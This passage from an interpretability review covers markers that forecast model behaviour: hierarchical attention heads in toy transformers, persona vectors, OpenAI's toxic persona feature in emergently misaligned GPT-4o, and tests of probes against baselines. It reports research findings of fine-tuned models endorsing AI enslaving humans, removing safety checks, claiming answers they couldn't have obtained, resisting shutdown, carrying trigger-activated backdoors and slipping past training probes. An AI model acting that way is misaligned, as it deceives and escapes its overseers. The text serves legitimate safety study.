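A network gives its answer at a token that marks the end of the string, so Li and colleagues examined how each head distributes its attention from that token. They call a bracket a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(()", only the third symbol is a violation. A head tracks violations on this string if some threshold separates its attention to the third symbol from its attention to all the others. For example, it might give the third symbol 0.40 of its attention and the other five 0.12 each. A head also tracks violations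 if it gives the third symbol less attention than the others, such as 0.05 for the third symbol and 0.19 for each of the others.

A hierarchical head is one that tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Nearly all such heads belong to one of two types:

- A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations.
- A sign-matching head attends more to the violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and more to the other brackets if it isn't.

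Among the networks with hierarchical heads on ID strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. None of the one-layer networks had either type, which fits their failure to learn the nesting rule.

The presence of a hierarchical head is a marker that can be computed from ID strings alone. Chou and colleagues screened 18 general-purpose candidate markers, whereas Li and colleagues looked for a pattern that would make sense in a network that nests. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule, but only 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head. The 96% is also less impressive because only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned clearly toward counting, so predicting nesting for them would often have been right without the marker.

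Training settings are therefore an important baseline. On held-out networks, the head-based rule had an AUROC of 0.85, while the training settings alone reached 0.95. When the held-out networks had settings that the predictor had not seen, the heads scored 0.73 and the settings 0.54. So someone who has already tested many networks trained in the same way can use the settings and ignore the attention patterns. The heads help when the settings are new, although 0.73 is a modest score.

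Hierarchical heads also help distinguish between networks with the same depth and weight decay. Li and colleagues grouped networks by these two settings and compared those within each group that showed a mixture of behaviour. In every such group, the median network without a hierarchical head did no better on out-of-distribution strings than the bottom quarter of networks with one.

### What happens when the pattern is removed

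To test whether the heads produce the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. This stops the heads from tracking violations but leaves the rest of the network intact. If the heads implement the rule, out-of-distribution accuracy should fall.

It fell in networks with violation-detecting heads and rose in networks with sign-matching heads, so the sign-matching heads had been working against the rule that their presence predicts. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result. Ablating one head at a time also did, though the effects were smaller.

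One possible reason is that every OOD string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head then attends to the well-placed brackets and away from the misplaced ones that make the string invalid. Spreading attention evenly gives the misplaced brackets more weight. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on OOD strings. They don't think the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove unused parts but makes these heads more common.

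The reversal depends on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads:

| Type of head | Effect of ablation on OOD accuracy, heads classified on ID strings | Effect of ablation on OOD accuracy, heads classified on OOD strings |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | Tends to fall | Falls |
| Sign-matching | Tends to fall | Rises |

A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on ID strings consistently favor violations on OOD strings, which may explain part of the difference. A forecaster has only ID strings, and ablating the heads identified from those strings tends to lower OOD accuracy, as one would expect if they helped produce the rule. A researcher can identify the heads that clearly suppress the rule only by running the OOD strings, which would reveal the network's rule directly. The experiment still shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but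 it doesn't show that the marker used for the forecast does so.

Making every head attend evenly may also put a network in a state it never reaches in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often do this.

### A causal test on familiar data can mislead

The same ablation substantially changed OOD accuracy but lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across networks. A researcher who ran the test only on ID strings, as is usual, would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter.

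Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A simpler possibility is that a damaged network can still reject ID strings that break the nesting rule by counting, because they all have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The ID test would then miss the damage because none of its strings require the network to check nesting. Under either explanation, a negative ablation result on ID data is weak evidence that a component won't matter on other data.

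### Forming questions in English

For the second task, Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. These networks are larger, with six layers and about 19 million parameters each, and differ essentially only in their random seeds. They should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule moves "doesn't" and the second moves "does". Every network was perfect on ID sentences, where the two rules agree.

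The marker is an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the network starts the question, gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% favored the main-clause rule on out-of-distribution sentences. These 59 included 85% of the networks that favored it.

Those percentages correspond to 45 of the 59 networks with the head and 8 of the 20 without it. The difference is statistically significant, but predicting the main-clause rule for every network would have been right for 53 of the 79 (67%), and using the head's presence to predict the rule raises this only to 57 (72%). The pattern is also ambiguous. In ID sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to it might be following either rule.

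Ablating these heads had no statistically significant effect on the average probability that the networks gave to the main auxiliary on OOD sentences, which rose by 0.2 percentage points with one method and fell by 0.7 with another. ID accuracy stayed perfect. In this task the marker, chosen on ID data alone, has some predictive value but no detectable causal role. This separates prediction from causation more cleanly than the bracket task does, but the marker predicts much less well here.

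### Does the explanation have to be true?

Li and colleagues defend their approach as instrumentalist. In the philosophy of science, realists hold that the concepts in a good theory, such as quarks, refer to things that exist, while instrumentalists hold that the purpose of a theory is to predict what we can observe. To an instrumentalist, "this network represents nesting" is a good description if it helps predict the network's answers, even if no component carries out the rule in the way the description implies.

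Li and colleagues also argue that causal tests don't deserve their special status. Geneticists learn a great deal from correlations, such as the one between red hair and the response to painkillers, and their interventions can mislead. For example, editing a gene with CRISPR can activate a tumor-suppressing protein, so the cells that survive tend to be those where the protein is defective. They see no reason why isolating one mechanism in a neural network should be easier.

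Many researchers in the field want more than prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal and "ontic", meaning they refer to what is really in the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a layer whose activations predict a refusal doesn't necessarily compute it. Li and colleagues mostly respect this limit, because they claim only that the heads indicate the rule.

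*Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017) discusses a reasonable way to settle such disputes: require any aim of science beyond prediction to add something of value. Knowledge of causes meets this requirement when someone wants to change a network. An engineer who noticed that sign-matching heads accompany nesting might try to strengthen them, but the ablations suggest that this would make the network nest less. The drugs that suppressed premature heartbeats failed for a similar reason. The causal role of the heads matters much less to someone who only has to choose between finished networks.

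In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) go further than Li and colleagues. They think methods that read a model's internal states are too fragile to establish whether it has anything like beliefs or intentions, and they want interpretability grounded in behaviour. The bracket task partly supports their view, because anyone who knows the two candidate rules can test the network on a few strings like "())(". Attention patterns would be most useful when nobody knows which rules to test, but then it would also be hard to know which pattern to look for.

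### Why causal features often predict better

The results of Li and colleagues are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues because the two groups predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers were wrong. In that setting, restricting a probe to causal features removes many accidental associations. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network follows, and they could check the association across many separately trained networks. An association that is accidental in one network is unlikely to hold across the others.

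Causal features also help predict only the quantity they control. In Qwen3-Coder, they gave Campos and colleagues an advantage in predicting whether the model's verdict on a program in a new language was right, but not in predicting whether the program worked. Neither causal method beat the best non-causal method on the second task, and in gpt-oss-20b the AUROC of value probing was 0.068 lower. gpt-oss-20b also had directions that controlled the verdict without predicting errors, the opposite of the sign-matching heads, which predict a rule without producing it.

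Predictive and causal features can differ in ordinary language models too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a linear probe that detects true statements from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The features the probe relied on most overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Ablating features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The probe's success was therefore weak evidence about which features drive the output, but the experiment didn't test whether the probe-only features would predict behaviour on new kinds of input.

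### From toy networks to real ones

Li and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of comparable networks to check whether a head type is associated with a rule. A developer with one large language model has no such population, and each head probably matters less in a large model. Li and colleagues also expect interpretable patterns to be harder to find when nobody knows the possible out-of-distribution behaviours.

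*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and had AI agents predict how edits to the prompts would change it. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcript, which is further reason for caution.

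## Predicting how fine-tuning will change a model's character

Two markers from 2025 are meant to help developers predict whether fine-tuning a language model will change anything besides the intended skill. Each measures the model's activations along a single direction. Researchers can also push the activations along that direction to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Emergent misalignment

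Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws in the answers. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

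These rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the 20% comes from eight selected questions and that the rate on a set of 48 was 6%.

When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, say for a class on security, the same code did not produce similar misalignment, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intent the assistant seems to have. A developer who tested only the model's coding, the in-distribution task here, would miss the problem.

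### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a marker for any trait that someone can describe, such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the procedure:

1. Write two opposed instructions, one telling the model to be evil and one telling it to be harmless.
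2. Have the model answer questions under each instruction. Asked about a neighbor's lost wallet, the "evil" model might advise keeping the cash.
3. Have another model score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail.
4. Average the activations in one layer over the remaining answers of each kind, and subtract.

The result is the persona vector,

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-},$$

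where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for the evil answers and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for the harmless ones. With only two activations, averages of $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$ would give $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5.

To measure what fine-tuning has done, researchers average the activations on the same prompts before and after it, and compute how far the average has moved along the vector:

$$\text{shift} = (\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

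If the average moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 3)$, the shift is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) says that Chen, Arditi and colleagues reported a strong correlation between this shift and how strongly the fine-tuned models displayed the trait. They also found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more evil, which few people would guess from reading the data.

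Measuring the shift requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can detect a change but not forecast one. To forecast a change, Chen, Arditi and colleagues score the training data. They run the training answers through the original model, measure how far the activations lie along the persona vector, and subtract the same measurement for the model's own answers to those prompts. A large positive difference suggests that the data will push the model toward the trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with estimates of how each example would change the weights, and reports finding the responsible examples more accurately.

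### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Without choosing a trait in advance, they measured how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million features had risen on 44 test prompts. These features form the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses to describe activations in the model's middle layer.

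The researchers took 1,000 candidates from this ranking and steered GPT-4o with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by having it play a character.

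The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects they examined. But they had ranked the features by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models, so some of this success comes from the selection. It would be fairer to test the feature on models that weren't used to choose it.

Two further experiments come closer to that. In the first, Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in their behavioural test when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The feature had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the test still showed 0% misalignment.

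This is limited evidence of forecasting, because the experiment compares separate models instead of following one model over time. The feature responds to amounts of bad data too small for the behavioural test to detect, which would warn a developer who planned to add more data of the same kind. But the experiment doesn't show that the model trained on 5% bad data was going to misbehave. If that model was safe to use, rejecting it because of the feature would have been a false alarm.

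In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than that of a comparison model. In other tests, the model more often claimed to have answers it couldn't have obtained and removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. The feature's activity was therefore a useful warning of a kind of misbehaviour that the researchers had not used to find the feature.

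### Between a marker and a mechanism

Computing a persona vector requires no knowledge of circuits, since it is only the difference between two averages. The toxic persona feature comes from a mechanistic reverse-engineering tool, but Wang and colleagues use it as a single measurement. Neither shows the steps between the direction and a particular malicious answer.

Both markers have causal evidence behind them, unlike the geometric markers for image classifiers. Steering toward the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Researchers have steered models with persona vectors in the same way.

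Steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but fine-tuning may also work in other ways. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. About half the misalignment therefore did not depend on that direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined features that had become less active after training on bad advice. Restoring one of them, which is most active where the assistant's reply begins, reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models studied. Many of the features that reduced misalignment when restored caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. Someone who monitors only the toxic persona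 feature would miss the drop in these features' activity.

Several features together can also indicate how a model will misbehave. Wang and colleagues found that a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously bad advice than in models trained on subtly bad advice. The models in which this feature was more active also gave more absurd answers. This comparison used only one training run per data set.

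### Replications on other models

A direction taken from the original model is useful for forecasting only if it still represents the same trait as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, its initial training on general text. They could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early versions still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones. The results were similar on a second model, Apertus-8B. Humor developed more slowly than evil, and its vector had only a weak effect even at the end of pretraining. The steering results suggest that the directions are stable, but the experiment didn't test whether they produce accurate forecasts.

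Other researchers have confirmed that such features play a causal role in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features in four models that could raise the misalignment rate to as much as 62%, or bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. But data can score high on a persona feature without making a model misaligned. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did.

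The training method also affects how much a model's character changes. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. A score computed only from the data and the original model would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't have predicted the difference.

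The shift in activations did distinguish the two methods. LoRA moved the model toward the misaligned persona, and full fine-tuning moved it away. However, in a second, independent measurement, both methods moved the model away from the persona, LoRA less so. A developer who checked only for a shift toward the persona would have missed the misaligned model in that measurement.

A simpler predictor, which other methods should beat, is how well aligned the model was before fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models that started out better aligned deteriorated more after training on insecure code ($r = -0.60$). This may be partly because a well-behaved model has more room to get worse, and the researchers acknowledge that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

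### Forecasting before or just after training starts

Nadaf tried to forecast misalignment from the first training step. For each of 75 groups of prompts, he measured how strongly that step favored a misaligned answer over an aligned one. This measurement correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change in the same preference over up to 375 steps. But it mostly predicted which prompts are easy to shift by any training, since the preference also rose when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. It also didn't predict which data set would do more harm. Models trained on plain insecure code, which was expected to do more harm, gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

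*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a way to forecast the effects of fine-tuning without doing it. The researchers average the model's internal representations of the training data, add this average to the original model's activations, and observe how its answers change. For data that secretly gave Qwen2.5-32B a preference for pandas, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would show this preference. After training, 63.4% did. The forecast got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size of the effect, while searches based on keywords or meaning predicted no effect.

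Another option is to have an AI system read the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of over 5,000 questions about whether a given data set would make a given model noticeably worse in one of 16 ways, such as deception or sycophancy. The researchers trained the forecaster on results from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with new data sets.

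| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model to be fine-tuned, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Leading language models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four numerical signals | 0.785 |
| A simple statistical model using the same four signals | 0.801 |

Two of the signals come from an AI auditor, which reads the data and judges how consistently the examples push toward the failure in question and how strongly they push toward any failure. The other two are how often that failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. None of the four signals requires access to activations, so markers such as persona vectors should at least match this method to justify the extra work. Chen, Lee and colleagues couldn't compare it with the method from *From Data to Behavior* because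 many of their test models were closed.

They measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which is an important limitation. Using the forecasts to remove suspicious examples improved the models' performance on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

Reading the data can also fail to reveal how training on it will change a model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though a reader would see only numbers in them.

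### Traits nobody thought to look for

Extracting a persona vector starts with a description of the trait, so the method can't find a trait that nobody has described. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits whose direction the standard procedure can't extract even with a description, although the researchers could recover one by using the vector from a related fine-tuned model.

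SAEs are more promising here because they provide millions of candidate features without anyone choosing a trait. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, as if they had no test for misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. A developer would then have to interpret about 100 features and decide which were dangerous. Wang and colleagues decided by steering the model and scoring its answers on a test for misalignment, which requires knowing what to test for.

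The toxic persona feature can also miss malicious behavior. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, the model began to produce some malicious replies, but the feature was not very active. They think this is a different effect, because the malicious replies appeared together with incoherent ones, but a developer relying on the feature would still have missed the problem.

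Markers can also miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model trained to act evil only when a trigger was present. The model's reading on the evil vector stayed near normal until the trigger appeared. Ordinary fine-tuning can also leave a model misaligned only in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then passed the standard test almost perfectly, but a system prompt about coding brought the misalignment back on two of eight questions. A marker computed on the standard prompts could also miss this misalignment, because those prompts lack the coding context.

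In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that ordinary-looking data about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when used to train it. To help researchers study such cases, Ye and colleagues built 6,575 data sets that look mostly harmless but each cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed.

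Machine-learning researchers tried to predict which behaviour fine-tuning on each of 64 data sets would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many data sets caused several behaviours. Always answering that the model would resist shutdown would have beaten the researchers, since 67% of the data sets had that effect. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol chose from a list of eight behaviours, which a developer worried about an unknown trait would not have.

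### Training against the marker

A developer who sees a worrying reading may be tempted to train the model until the reading looks normal, which turns the marker into a surrogate endpoint. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the danger as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

Drake and Eberstadt found that steering models away from the misaligned persona while training them on bad medical advice made them more misaligned. Misaligned answers increased from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Steering in random directions did not have this effect. One possible reason is that training had to change the weights more in the persona's direction to fit the bad advice. That would be consistent with a technique from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who steer *toward*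 the unwanted trait during training so that fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction.

Nadaf got the opposite result by removing four persona directions from the activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. This could defeat the purpose of the training for a developer who wanted the model to learn a useful skill from that data.

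The marker may no longer work after fine-tuning. The best evidence comes from linear probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used as the only signal for improving a model's behaviour. With the probes kept fixed, the models' activations soon moved entirely to the "safe" side of the probes' boundaries, but their behaviour stayed much the same and they went on helping with harmful requests.

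Updating the probes after every training step worked much better. Harmful answers became less common, and the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe. New linear probes trained on the finished models could still detect harmful text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before. This is good evidence that training against a marker doesn't always spoil it.

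However, the harmfulness probes were trained and tested on prewritten examples, so their scores mainly show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. Catching a model's own remaining bad answers could be harder. The probes also didn't indicate what a good answer would be. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced garbled text. Updating a probe requires labeled examples of the unwanted behaviour, which nobody will have for a trait they haven't thought of.

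## Interpretability tools tested against simple baselines

Like persona vectors, other interpretability tools need to improve on simpler methods by enough to justify the extra effort. Two research groups made this comparison, and a third showed how the choice of score can hide whether a method gives any warning.

### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar formats

Researchers can't check the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against the concepts a language model uses, because nobody knows what those concepts are. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that a good dictionary should at least improve on existing methods at some useful task. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

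The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests, some with extra instructions wrapped around them. Some wrappers were known ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Others turned an alarming text into a harmless request, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used collections of requests and wrappers that the classifiers had not seen.

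The researchers expected SAE features to help because a linear probe can use every activation in a layer, which gives it many chances to pick up a spurious correlation. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE features. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a feature for each, a sparse probe should use only those features.

The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE probes, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the OOD prompts. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the OOD ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

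Part of the problem is that an SAE discards information. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions with one trained on the original activations. The probe trained on reconstructions had an AUROC 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on OOD prompts, so testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless requests contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences, which also helped the linear probe because it might otherwise have relied on them.

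The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and explore other topics, such as comparing a model before and after training. They based this on their own results, negative results from other groups, and known faults in SAEs, such as missing concepts. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and they did not call for abandoning mechanistic work.

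### Is probing a fair test?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improves results when the method for each task is chosen by its performance on validation data. When training data were plentiful and balanced, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the set slightly lowered average performance on new data. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

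On eight out-of-distribution data sets, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes. The researchers found the reason in one case, where the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

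Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent success. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers let the SAE probes use all the tokens, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the standard methods a good way to use all the tokens.

Linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize whether a passage contains the answer to a question, then tested them on other kinds of unanswerable question, such as equations with a missing variable. Both linear probes and SAE features transferred well to some kinds and badly to others. On questions about celebrities, the linear probe did badly and a few SAE features did considerably better. Sometimes there were SAE features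 that worked well on a new data set, but the usual method of choosing features on the training data did not find them. The near-perfect result for harmful intent may therefore be due more to that task than to the general reliability of linear probes.

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes an advantage on out-of-distribution data. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A fairer test would let a person read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use. Choosing features this way could help when someone knows about a spurious correlation but has no labeled data that separate it from the real signal. Marks had demonstrated this approach on a classifier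 influenced by gender, though he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well there.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs if they fail where linear probes succeed. That seems right for a company that has labeled examples and wants a detector. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether SAEs can help find problems that nobody has labeled.

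The DeepMind test resembles deployment fairly closely, since a company could run the same probe on every incoming prompt with little compute. But real attackers would adapt to the probe, and the two held-out wrappers for harmful requests weren't designed to evade it. The test also doesn't measure whether anyone can forecast the model's own failures, because a request counted as harmful whether or not Gemma would have refused it.

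### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Karvonen and colleagues tested forecasts of behaviour more directly in August 2026. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches for odd behaviour in a language model and identifies its triggers. Most of its prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them and writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing it. The investigator then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

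In one case a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference.

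The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they excluded experiments with changes in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each of those edits worth trying.

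A second AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. It saw the conversation, a description of the behaviour and its original frequency, and a description of the edit. In some runs the agent could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The agent chose a stretch of the conversation and asked whatever it liked.
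- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a single token. The agent could choose up to 32 tokens per request.
- The SAE listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a short description of each.

All three had helped in earlier studies of models with planted quirks. The table gives the AUROC of three agents on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
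|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. Varying the number of requests did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning.

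### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed 8% to 16% of Claude's yes-or-no answers, depending on the tool, mostly toward saying that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that the tools' descriptions rarely identify what causes the behaviour. The descriptions usually mention both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but the agent can already see both in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction made from the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

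The autoencoder's descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these descriptions, the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. Without the autoencoder, the agent had noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

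Planted quirks are easier to find because narrow fine-tuning tends to fill the activations with concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The toxic persona feature also proved useful in narrowly fine-tuned models. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the activations contain no unrelated concept that would stand out.

The result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues barred the agents from changing the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. This rule excludes activation patching and methods such as Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation. The agents also had no access to circuits, so CHIVE does not test mechanistic reverse-engineering as a whole.

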